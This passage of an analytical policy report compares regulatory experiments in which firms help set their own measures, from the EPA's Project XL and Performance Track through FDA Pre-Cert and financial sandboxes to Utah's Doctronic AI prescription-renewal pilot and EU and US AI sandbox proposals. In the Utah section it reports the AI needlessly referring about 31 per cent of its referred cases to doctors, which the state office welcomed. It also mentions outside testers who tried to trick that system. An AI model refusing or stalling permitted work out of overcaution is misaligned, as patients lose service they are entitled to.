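The EPA probably needed these improvements before it could run any similar programme. But the evidence that they made negotiations faster was thin. Atlantic Steel was a single case, and Andersen was still waiting for its permit more than a year later. Better procedures also helped the EPA reach agreements, but not necessarily find out whether those agreements reduced pollution.

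The lessons the EPA drew in 2000 have the same limitation. The agency concluded that experiments were possible with strong safeguards, that some businesses and communities were eager to take more responsibility, and that citizens could help find solutions. These conclusions are plausible, but the agency could have learned most of this from the negotiations alone. None of them includes the size of an effect or the kinds of firm that would respond.

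Lund warned in early 2000 that it was "far too early" to judge the programme's long-term effect, which was fair when most projects were new. But in May 2009 the EPA was still presenting the main benefit as yet to come. Its web page *Evaluating Innovations in Environmental Policy and Management* described applying the lessons of pilots to national programmes as the "greatest potential and anticipated benefit" of its work on innovation. In a 2011 filing, the EPA described its pilots as "carefully controlled" tests, much like an engineer's tests of separate components, but Project XL had rarely met that standard.

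## What happened in later programmes where firms chose their own targets?

Many more sites joined when they could choose their own goals instead of negotiating them, but regulators still could not show that members performed better than similar sites that stayed out. In 2000, while Project XL was still running, the EPA opened Performance Track, which let factories and offices choose their own environmental goals and gave them a standard set of benefits. The programme admitted 783 facilities before it closed in 2009. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot with nine companies to test whether it could review medical software faster by appraising the developer as well as the product. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 after deciding that it could not run such a scheme under existing law.

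### How Performance Track worked

*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) traces the programme to a 1999 report in which EPA officials pictured the country's facilities as a bell curve, with leaders at one end, laggards at the other and most in the middle. The officials planned to reward the leaders with praise and lighter oversight, and to shift inspectors to the laggards. They hoped other facilities would improve to qualify. Coglianese, a law professor, and Nash, a policy researcher at Harvard, studied the programme for several years, partly with EPA money.

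Two earlier trials of the idea had stayed very small. The EPA chose 12 facilities for its Environmental Leadership Program in 1995. Its Boston office then wrote to 1,300 possible members of a similar scheme called StarTrack, which had 15 members by 1999. Managers in StarTrack complained about the cost of taking part and about benefits they never received, so the EPA tried to make Performance Track inexpensive to join.

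A facility had to meet four conditions. It needed an environmental management system, a set of internal procedures for planning, checking and correcting how its work affects the environment. It needed a sound record of obeying environmental law, although the EPA allowed up to two significant violations in three years. It had to keep its neighbours informed and respond to their concerns. It also had to promise improvements that no law required.

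The facility chose those improvements from an EPA list that included water use, energy use, waste, air emissions and noise. Most facilities set four goals for the next three years, and small ones set two. The EPA wanted the goals to be significant, but it let each facility decide how far to go and advised it to pick a level "consistent with its own situation, capabilities, and goals". The facility's own recent performance served as the baseline, so nobody had to argue about what it would have emitted under other rules. Members reported their progress every year and could reapply with new goals after three. The EPA could expel a member for making no progress, but not for missing a goal.

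In return, members could fly a Performance Track flag and meet senior EPA officials. They also became a low priority for routine federal inspections, could store hazardous waste on site for longer and could file some air pollution reports less often. In 2004 the EPA expected these regulatory concessions to save members only about $700,000 in total over three years. Coglianese and Nash put this at $1,350 per facility per year, which looks too high, since dividing $700,000 among just the first 227 members gives about $1,030 a year each. In a 2006 survey, regulatory concessions ranked last among 12 possible reasons for joining.

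### How membership grew

The EPA selected those 227 members by December 2000. The programme had 417 members by January 2007 and 547 when it closed. It received 1,044 applications in total and accepted 75 per cent. Project XL, where an agreement cost the company and the EPA hundreds of thousands of dollars to negotiate, had attracted fewer than 12 proposals a year.

Applicants to Performance Track filled in a 29-page form. EPA staff and a contractor checked each form, looked up the facility's compliance record and often helped the applicant correct mistakes. They did not visit facilities before admitting them, and eventually visited fewer than a third of those they admitted. The EPA's visits in 2003 found inadequate management systems at 15 of 24 facilities. The agency then required an independent assessment of every applicant's system, and the problem became less common.

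The programme was narrower than its membership figures suggest. Five organisations owned 142 of the final 547 sites, including 37 post offices and 28 sites belonging to the holiday company Forever Resorts. In 2005 about half of the members held no major pollution permit. Promising to use less electricity at a post office is different from negotiating an air rule for a pulp mill. Performance Track still reached far more factories than Project XL did, but very few of those that might have qualified. A study for the Boston office had claimed that more than 100,000 facilities nationwide could meet StarTrack's similar conditions.

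### Did members meet their goals?

Most firms met only some of their targets. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 40 Performance Track members. Thirty had completed a three-year cycle, and only two of those had met every goal. The other 28 most commonly met half of theirs. Across the whole sample, facilities improved on their baselines by an average of 16 per cent, but results ranged from a 57 per cent decline to a 100 per cent improvement. Five of the 40 were doing worse than when they joined.

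Members reported these results themselves, and the EPA did not validate them. Staff left figures they distrusted out of the national totals, and told the inspectors they had to do this more often than they would like. The inspectors also did not check the baselines or whether facilities had set goals for their most serious kinds of pollution.

Members could also adjust their results for changes in production, and each could choose a different unit of production for each goal. As with Intel's index, an adjusted figure could fall while the actual total rose. The inspectors thought such adjustments hid the real trend in pollution, so they used the unadjusted figures unless a facility had written the adjustment into its goal.

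Members reported only on the goals they had chosen. If a plant saved water but produced more waste, its report might mention only the water, so the EPA could not tell whether the plant's overall effect on the environment had improved. The agency set six national targets for the programme in 2005, based on members' promises, and the programme met one. Members' use of materials rose by 150,000 tons that year, although the target was a cut of 15,000 tons. In 2006 the programme met three of the six targets.

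Brian Mannix, the EPA official responsible for the programme, replied that the goals were deliberately ambitious "stretch" goals, like the earnings targets that companies announce and sometimes miss. The 30 facilities had set 118 goals and met half of them, which he considered a significant success. He also pointed out that members finishing a cycle in 2005 had together achieved 105 per cent of the energy savings they promised and 135 per cent of the promised cut in hazardous waste.

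Mannix was right that the share of goals met is a poor measure when firms set the goals themselves. A plant that promises to cut its waste by 5 per cent and cuts it by 6 succeeds, while one that promises 30 per cent and manages 20 fails, even though it made the larger cut. The EPA Office of Inspector General suggested that stricter standards could improve results by removing members that missed their goals, but that would probably have led members to promise less.

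But his defence has a gap, because nobody had estimated what each plant could reasonably have achieved. The EPA therefore could not tell an ambitious goal that a plant narrowly missed from an easy one that it neglected. The combined totals don't resolve this, because one large plant can make up for many small failures. The EPA's own review of members finishing between 2003 and 2005 found that, on average across seven kinds of goal, 46 per cent of facilities fell short.

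### Were members better than other facilities?

The EPA described members as "top performers" but never compared them with facilities that had not applied. Its inspectors made a rough comparison using two national databases. Of the 35 sampled facilities that regulators had inspected, 22 had no compliance problems and beat their industry's average on every measure, while the other 13 did worse than average on at least one. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average in 2003. Mannix took this as confirmation that members "lead their peers".

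The figures are encouraging, but beating an average can be easy when a few very large plants raise it, as they tend to do with toxic releases. If nine plants release 10 tons each and a tenth releases 910, the average is 100 tons and nine of the ten plants beat it. The inspectors compared members with averages and did not rank them within their industries, so their results can't show how many members were near the top.

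Coglianese and Nash also compared facilities that the EPA admitted up to early 2004 with applicants that it rejected or that withdrew. The admitted facilities released a smaller quantity of toxic chemicals, about three million pounds less on average in two of the three statistical models. The EPA had not used toxic releases to choose members, so its screening worked better in this respect than the agency had reason to expect. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the releases by their risk to health. The comparison also leaves out facilities that never applied.

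For 129 members, the researchers could also use an EPA model that ranks facilities by the danger their releases pose, taking account of toxicity and how many people live nearby. Eighty-three of the 129 fell in the riskier half of all the facilities in the model. They were not necessarily badly run, because the model does not adjust for size or type of industry. A large, careful chemical plant in a city can rank as riskier than a small, careless workshop in the country.

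Coglianese and Nash found no evidence that members generally outperformed similar facilities. They also compared five members with matched non-members and surveyed 3,947 facilities, and concluded that the main difference was that members were more "extroverted". Their managers valued government recognition and sought out contact with officials and neighbours. This is plausible, since recognition was the programme's main reward.

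Coglianese and Nash wrote in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, a summary of the research in The Regulatory Review, that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success". They had not shown, however, that membership made no difference. Many members did reduce their pollution, but they most often chose goals that also reduce a company's bills, such as saving energy or water and producing less waste. Some would surely have made those savings anyway. Even Mannix acknowledged that the EPA could not attribute the improvements solely to the programme.

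### Why Performance Track closed

Environmental groups had objected to the programme for years. In 2005 John Walke, a lawyer at NRDC, warned the EPA not to confuse correlation with causation when it counted members' achievements. About 30 other groups supported him in January 2006 and criticised the programme for including repeat offenders. Fourteen members appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years. Two Democratic members of Congress questioned the programme's budget in 2007, and NBC and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran critical investigations in 2008.

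The *Inquirer* quoted Lisa Jackson calling Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Six days later, President-elect Barack Obama announced that he would nominate her to run the EPA. In March 2009 she announced the programme's closure, saying it "was developed in a different era". It formally ended in May.

Money was probably another reason. The programme employed about 18 people at headquarters, plus regional staff, and some EPA officials doubted that writing special rules for a few hundred plants was a good use of their time. The expected savings on inspections had mostly not materialised, because states carry out most inspections and only 11 of 57 states and territories had made members a lower priority for them.

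Performance Track's defenders thought its main benefit would come later. Daniel Fiorino, the EPA official who had been hopeful about reducing Project XL's costs, went on to run the programme. He argued that facilities with strong records and sound management needed different oversight from others, and that Performance Track had shown regulators could identify them. Coglianese and Nash called that claim untenable because the EPA could not show that members did better than other facilities. The evidence favours Coglianese and Nash, though Fiorino's idea could still work if a regulator had comparable data on all facilities. Many states evidently still saw value in the approach, since at least 15 were running nearly identical programmes in 2014.

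### The FDA's plan to appraise the developer

The FDA's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, covered software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device, such as an app that checks for signs of an irregular heartbeat. Developers can improve such software every few weeks, but Congress had designed the FDA's review system in 1976 for hardware that changes slowly. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would examine how a company builds and maintains its software, then ask for less evidence about each product. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quoted an FDA official named O'Leary as saying the aim was to replace "an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous".

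The FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 and chose nine companies that September. It stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get White House approval before collecting identical information from ten or more parties. The companies helped develop the scheme and supplied examples from their own work. Other companies later volunteered products for testing.

The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) describes how the parts would fit together. Officials would first carry out an "excellence appraisal" to judge whether the company had a culture of quality and upheld principles such as patient safety. They would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. If it did, the company would submit a shorter application than usual. After the product went on sale, the company would keep sending the FDA data on how it performed.

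In the first trial appraisals, officials spent three or four days at a company while its staff explained how they worked. Later the FDA asked companies to send evidence in advance, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it considered this a workable alternative. Officials at first asked what a company did to ensure quality, but later they wanted it to prove with numbers that its methods worked.

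The companies supplied many of those numbers from indicators they already used. The FDA collected these indicators, and others from a public workshop and published research, in a draft library and matched them to its principles. In 2020 it was still working out what level of performance would count as excellent.

This approach saved companies from inventing new measures for the regulator, but it made their results hard to compare. Suppose two companies report how quickly they fix faults. The first counts from the day a user complains and reports 12 days. The second counts from the day its engineers confirm the fault and reports 5 days. If the second company takes 10 days to confirm a complaint, its users wait 15 days, longer than the first company's users. The FDA would have to know how each company counted before it could set a common threshold.

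The FDA had a related difficulty monitoring software after sale. It found plenty of indicators of whether people could use the software easily and whether companies dealt with safety risks promptly, but had more trouble finding indicators of whether the software made patients healthier. This mattered because the law requires reasonable assurance that a device is effective as well as safe, and a popular, reliable app may not improve anyone's health. The agency hoped eventually to collect much of the data automatically from companies' systems, but in 2020 it was still planning how to do so.

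### The test against ordinary review

Unlike Project XL, the pilot had a built-in comparison. The FDA planned to review the same product twice, once in the ordinary way and once using a mock application that relied partly on the company's appraisal. If the shorter review gave officials an equally sound basis for a decision, they could justify asking for less. The mock review had no effect on the real decision, so patients faced no extra risk. But no product reached the market based on the shorter review alone, so the FDA could not learn how such products would perform in use.

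The FDA first tested the shorter review on applications it had already decided. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the agency thought these early tests supported the approach. The agency's conclusions a year later were more cautious. Officials had withheld some of the usual software documents from reviewers, and the amount they had to put back to reach a comparable result varied, for reasons the FDA did not yet know.

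The tests also raised the problem of how far reviewers could trust a company's appraisal. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report on the pilot, explained that a reviewer could work with either a brief statement that a company had passed its appraisal or a full account to study in depth. A summary of moderate length was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. The FDA therefore had to choose between relying completely on the certificate and rechecking much of the work, which would use up some of the time the scheme was meant to save.

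For new products, the FDA used De Novo classification, a legal route for devices unlike any already on the market. Few of the nine companies' products were suitable. When the FDA classifies a new kind of device, the conditions it sets also apply to every later device that is substantially equivalent. The agency therefore could not set conditions for a company in the pilot without also setting them for competitors whose methods it had never appraised. The EPA had the opposite problem in Project XL, where it could write a rule for one plant but struggled to extend it to others.

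### What the FDA concluded

The FDA decided that its plan was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that Congress would have to change the law. It could not make companies provide information that existing law did not already require. The nine companies volunteered a lot of information, but the agency struggled to turn it into a method that would give consistent results across companies. The agency said it had learned much from the appraisals about how companies develop and manage medical software.

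According to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*, at least one medical technology group raised the legal difficulty before the planned launch, arguing that the FDA should first have to get approval from Congress. McCarty (2022) noted in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* that the missing authority had weakened the pilot itself, because the agency could not legally keep the results separate from other companies' applications.

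Supporters drew a different lesson from the same facts. Silverman, who once led the FDA's work on whether device makers comply with its rules, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the concept deserves a second attempt with more support from Congress. The argument is reasonable, because a test with few suitable products and no power to demand data could not show that the idea was wrong. New powers would let the FDA require the same indicators from every company and would remove the side effect on competitors, but the FDA would still have to work out how to measure a health benefit and how well a good appraisal of a company predicts the safety of its next product.

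### Did easier entry make results easier to verify?

Only Performance Track tested whether easier entry would attract more participants, because the FDA kept its pilot small on purpose. The table compares both programmes with Project XL.

| | Project XL | Performance Track | FDA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 51 agreements | 783 facilities admitted | 9 companies |
| Who chose the measures | Company and regulators, by negotiation | Each facility, from an EPA list | FDA, drawing on companies' own indicators |
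| Could a regulator enforce the targets? | Some of them | No | No targets set |
| Comparison | Estimate of what ordinary rules would have produced | None in the design | Ordinary review of the same product |

Performance Track grew partly because it required less of firms, but it also offered them less. Coglianese and Nash argue that low demands and small rewards tend to go together. An agency that offers a valuable benefit, such as an exemption from a rule, has to demand more in return and check more carefully, which deters firms. It can admit almost any firm if it offers only a flag and a slightly longer deadline. If they are right, the extra members do not show that the EPA had found an easier way to run Project XL.

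Verification became weaker in one respect. Intel's neighbours could compare its emissions with a legal limit and sue if the company exceeded it, whereas a Performance Track member's neighbours could read its annual report but could do nothing about a missed goal or see what the facility had chosen to leave out. Performance Track used the facility's past performance as the baseline, which avoided the argument that defeated 3M's project but did not account for what the facility would have done anyway.

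The most useful evidence about Performance Track's members came from outside the programme. Researchers could compare members with other facilities on toxic releases because federal law required every large user of the listed chemicals to report them. They had no such data on water or energy use, where members claimed some of their largest savings. The FDA also lacked comparable data, because its nine companies sent indicators that did not match. An AI developer's own safety indicators would be just as hard to interpret unless its competitors had to report the same ones, measured in the same way.

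## What have regulatory sandboxes and waivers shown, from finance to AI?

Sandboxes and waivers have helped the firms that received them, but regulators have published little evidence about what happened to customers or what the regulators learned. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules temporarily waived. A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to act against a named firm for a described practice. Financial regulators made both tools popular in the 2010s, and several governments have since used them for AI. Utah agreed in October 2025 to let an AI system renew prescriptions and has published the contract and some early results.

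### Britain's sandbox for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers, announced its sandbox in 2015 and took the first applications in May 2016. A start-up could sell a new payment or lending product to real customers on a limited scale, while FCA staff gave advice and agreed safeguards for the test. Other countries copied the idea quickly. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen's review of the first ten years, cites counts of more than 50 countries with a sandbox and about 100 schemes worldwide by 2023. Allen, a law professor at American University, is a long-standing critic of the model.

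In 2017 the FCA assessed its own sandbox and concluded that firms were reaching the market faster, finding finance more easily and testing more products, and that its staff had helped them build in protection for consumers. Allen points out that the first three benefits go mainly to the firms. The FCA's evidence for the fourth was partly that it had written special safeguards with the firms, which doesn't show that customers were safer.

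The best-known independent study was published in 2024 by Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, relative to firms that had not entered. They also studied firms' survival and patenting. One explanation for the increase in capital is that the sandbox reduced investors' uncertainty about how the rules would apply. The economists could not rule out another explanation, that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval, in which case firms the FCA turned away may have found it harder to raise money.

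Neither explanation has much to do with consumers. Suppose two lenders each raise £5 million after leaving the sandbox. One lender's customers repay comfortably, while many of the other's fall into debt they cannot manage. A study of fundraising would count both as equally successful. It also would not measure whether the FCA had improved any of its rules, since investors do not pay for that. Cornelli and colleagues noted that their results did not show sandboxes were good for society overall. As in Project XL, the money firms gained was much easier to measure than the benefit to the public.

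### The no-action letter to Upstart

In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to the online lender Upstart. Upstart's model used applicants' education and work history, as well as their credit records, to predict whether they would repay a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. As regulators then interpreted the act, a lender that never asked about race could still break it if another factor, such as an applicant's college, put one group at a disadvantage and the lender had no good business reason for using it.

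In a letter, the bureau's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under that act for using the model. The letter did not suspend the act or bind courts or borrowers. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model for discrimination, compare it with conventional lending and report the results.

The bureau published some of those results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent across the racial, ethnic and sex groups tested. Upstart made the calculations, and the bureau noted that it had not replicated them. The conventional model was also hypothetical, so the comparison relied on an estimate of what another lender would have done. The EPA's comparison at Intel's plant relied on a similar kind of estimate.

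Higher approval rates for every group do not show that a model treats the groups fairly, because the gap between them can still grow. Suppose the conventional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model approves 20 per cent more of each, it approves 60 and 36. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 20 to 24. Upstart's separate tests for discrimination found no gap large enough to require further analysis under its compliance plan. But a law firm later examined the model under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups, and found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants.

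The bureau renewed the letter for three years in November 2020. In spring 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau needed time to review them. Upstart asked to give up the letter to avoid the wait, and the bureau ended it that June. 3M had likewise left Project XL partly because it could not accept the delay.

### A signed agreement in Utah

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and the agency that enforces a state rule can together sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes the rule for one company's AI product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule needs updating. One agreement lets ElizaChat introduce a mental health app in school districts in stages. Another, with the health technology company Doctronic,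 has drawn far more attention.

The contract with Doctronic is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescriptions. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. It also relaxed some rules for remote medical care, including a duty to give patients access to their records.

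Companies in Project XL had wanted protection from such lawsuits, but Utah deliberately preserved patients' right to sue. A patient harmed by the system therefore has a remedy, and Doctronic has a financial reason to be careful.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The company must tell patients they are dealing with AI, and it sends the office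 a monthly report.

The original contract divided the pilot into three phases, in which doctors would check less and less of the system's work.

| Phase | Patients | Check by a doctor | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between AI and doctor; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
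| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent each month | Customer satisfaction; time taken |

### Who chose the measures?

Doctronic proposed all of these measures in its application, which the office attached to the contract. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the office could not have used them to decide whether to stop the pilot if doctors had agreed with the AI in only 80 per cent of cases.

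Some of the measures are also weak evidence of safety. A reckless system that approved every request would have a perfect approval rate. Customer satisfaction doesn't measure health, a problem the FDA also had in its software pilot. Doctronic must report any patient harm it learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to hospital and never tell the company.

The office rejects the suggestion that companies set their own benchmarks. Applicants may propose them, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from independent clinicians. The 2024 act required the office to "work with participants to establish benchmarks". The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) removed that duty from May 2026 and added a requirement for the office to audit participants regularly. Later contracts are also stricter. Before the company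 Nolla Health can let its AI treat acne without a doctor's prior approval, doctors must agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time across hundreds of cases, and the system must not miss any condition that should have stopped it.

The office also tightened the test for Doctronic's second phase. Originally the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, so prescriptions for blood pressure pills don't count towards the total for blood thinners. The change is sensible, but 250 is still a small number for detecting rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250.

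### What the first results showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. When the AI referred a request to a doctor, the doctor thought it had been too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

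At those rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would accept 655 of them and question 65. The second doctor would accept about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor would approve. The AI would refer the remaining 280 requests, and the doctors would consider about 87 of those referrals unnecessary.

The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, and so could only raise the score. If a second doctor had also checked the renewals that the first doctor accepted and questioned 5 per cent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 86 per cent of all the AI's recommendations. The 91 per cent figure is more informative, but the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. Nobody has reported, for comparison, how often a second doctor would question renewals that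 human doctors issue in ordinary practice, where many sign them without speaking to the patient.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic would measure most of those later. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

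The office and the company have slightly different interests in the referrals that doctors considered unnecessary. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reported, and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would raise the approval rate, one of the company's benchmarks, and might save patients a wait, but it could also let through some cases that a doctor ought to see.

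### What critics changed

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office to call for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the agreement was a controlled test in which a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The pilot continued, but the board gained a working group that now comments on new proposals.

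Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved serious analysis but had raised other problems, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state had no plans for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state has since started an independent review and barred companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

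The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's full health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages against how much information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison for an experiment, because a requirement that ordinary practice does not meet would make the AI look worse than it is.

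Companies have been more enthusiastic about the programme than they were about Project XL. Applying takes work, since proposals run from 20 to more than 50 pages and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires a working version of the product for the office to test. Even so, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, mentioned about 40 new proposals awaiting evaluation. In October the state approved three more health pilots, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

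### From one agreement to a general law

In November 2026 the office published a draft law on AI in medicine for the legislature to consider in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes how the draft would sort AI systems by what they do before a clinician decides. A system that only drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis could operate freely. One that acts before a clinician has properly reviewed its output would need a regulatory mitigation agreement, which could not waive liability for malpractice.

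Under the draft, a clinician would have to evaluate each output for the individual patient before it took effect. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count. Doctronic's second and third phases rely on those methods, so the company would still need special permission for those phases.

The EPA had hoped to turn successful exemptions into general rules. Utah's draft would instead extend the safeguards to everyone and keep the exemption inside the sandbox, which is more prudent given how little evidence the state has. But the draft appeared before the office had published any results from renewals issued without a doctor's prior approval, so the state cannot have based it on their outcomes.

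### The European Union's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act requires each of the 27 member states to set up an AI sandbox or join one with other states. Under Article 57, a company can develop and test an AI system under a national authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The authority gives guidance rather than simply waiving the rules. If the company follows that guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaking the act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

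At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests, their results and what the participants learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies with the act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it into account. This gives firms something more durable than a temporary exemption. It also makes test quality important, because a lenient report could help a weak product reach the market.

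Under Article 58, the European Commission sets the common procedures. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes the Commission's December 2025 draft, under which each company and authority would agree on a plan covering objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. Companies would therefore help define their own tests, as they did in Utah. National authorities must also report each year to the EU's AI Office on good practice, incidents and lessons, which could make results easier to compare across countries than they were across Project XL's plants.

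The EU's AI sandboxes have so far produced almost nothing to compare. Member states originally had until August 2026 to set them up. In May of that year only one had a sandbox running, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to extend the deadline to August 2027. The same deal would let the AI Office open a sandbox for the whole EU. Small firms can enter free of charge, but critics doubt that many will have the lawyers and compliance staff to take part, and some think continued liability will deter developers.

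### The SANDBOX Act and Texas

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would offer broader relief. An AI company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming the federal rules it wanted waived or modified and explaining how it would manage the risks. Each agency concerned would have 90 days to decide, and an agency that missed the deadline would be presumed not to object. A company could appeal a refusal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. Waivers would last two years, and companies could renew them for a total of up to ten years, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes.

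The bill addresses two complaints about Project XL by sparing companies years of waiting and having one office settle disagreements between agencies. But the deadline would shift the risk of delay to the public, because an understaffed agency could lose its say over a complicated proposal by taking 91 days to review it. The appeal would also move the final decision from the experts who know the rule to an office whose job includes promoting technology. And a ten-year waiver is long for an experiment, particularly with AI, because the product at the end would have little in common with the one the agency first examined.

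Texas has an AI sandbox under a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the state licences they would otherwise need, and must report to the state every quarter.

### Do regulators learn from sandboxes?

Supporters argue that they do, and that no slower method can keep up with AI. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes, points out that the EU took years to pass its AI Act and conceived it before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. In a sandbox, regulators can see a product in use and adjust their requirements quickly. Utah, for example, changed the threshold for Doctronic's second phase within months.

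Allen doubts that regulators learn much of general value from sandboxes. Only firms that want relief apply, so a sandbox provides no information about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law or that insist the law does not apply to them. A regulator that has chosen a firm and wants it to succeed may also become its "cheerleader", and one that gets most of its information from the firm may come to share the firm's view of the risks. Allen raises these mainly as concerns and has little direct evidence of how often they distort a regulator's judgement.

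Her one detailed example is Doug Sarro's study of how Canadian regulators supervised cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators kept applying special terms to the platforms long after the firms had supposedly left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from ordinary finance, or after customers had suffered serious harm. If that is typical, a sandbox can turn into the permanent second track that EPA officials had ruled out for Project XL.

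A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources needed for a sandbox. It concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Many already run advice offices, where firms can ask how the rules apply and officials can ask how the technology works.

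Some of Allen's other arguments are less convincing now. She doubted that generative AI would be useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, and relied on the mistakes of 2024 models, which were far less capable than today's. But her argument about regulatory learning does not depend on how capable AI is, and Utah's experience partly supports it. The state improved its pilot mostly because doctors, academics and its own reviewers found gaps in the plan. The EPA had similarly learned more from arguments over the terms than from measured results.

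The first phase in Utah also needed little relief from the law. A doctor approved every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so an ordinary clinic using the AI as an assistant could probably have produced the same figures on how often doctors agreed with it. Only the second and later phases can provide evidence of how patients fare when nobody checks the renewal first.

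## Where do AI developers now help write the standards they are judged by?

Under most schemes for overseeing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers), each company writes its own safety standard. California's law requires the company to publish and follow that standard, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice also requires the company to justify its standard to a regulator. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies promised to hire auditors, but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

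By contrast, officials decide which models an unpublished federal testing framework covers, and they run the review. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let private inspectors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) propose the measures, subject to a federal official's approval. The table shows who does what under each scheme.

| Scheme | Who proposes the measures | Who approves them | Who measures | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
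|---|---|---|---|---|---|
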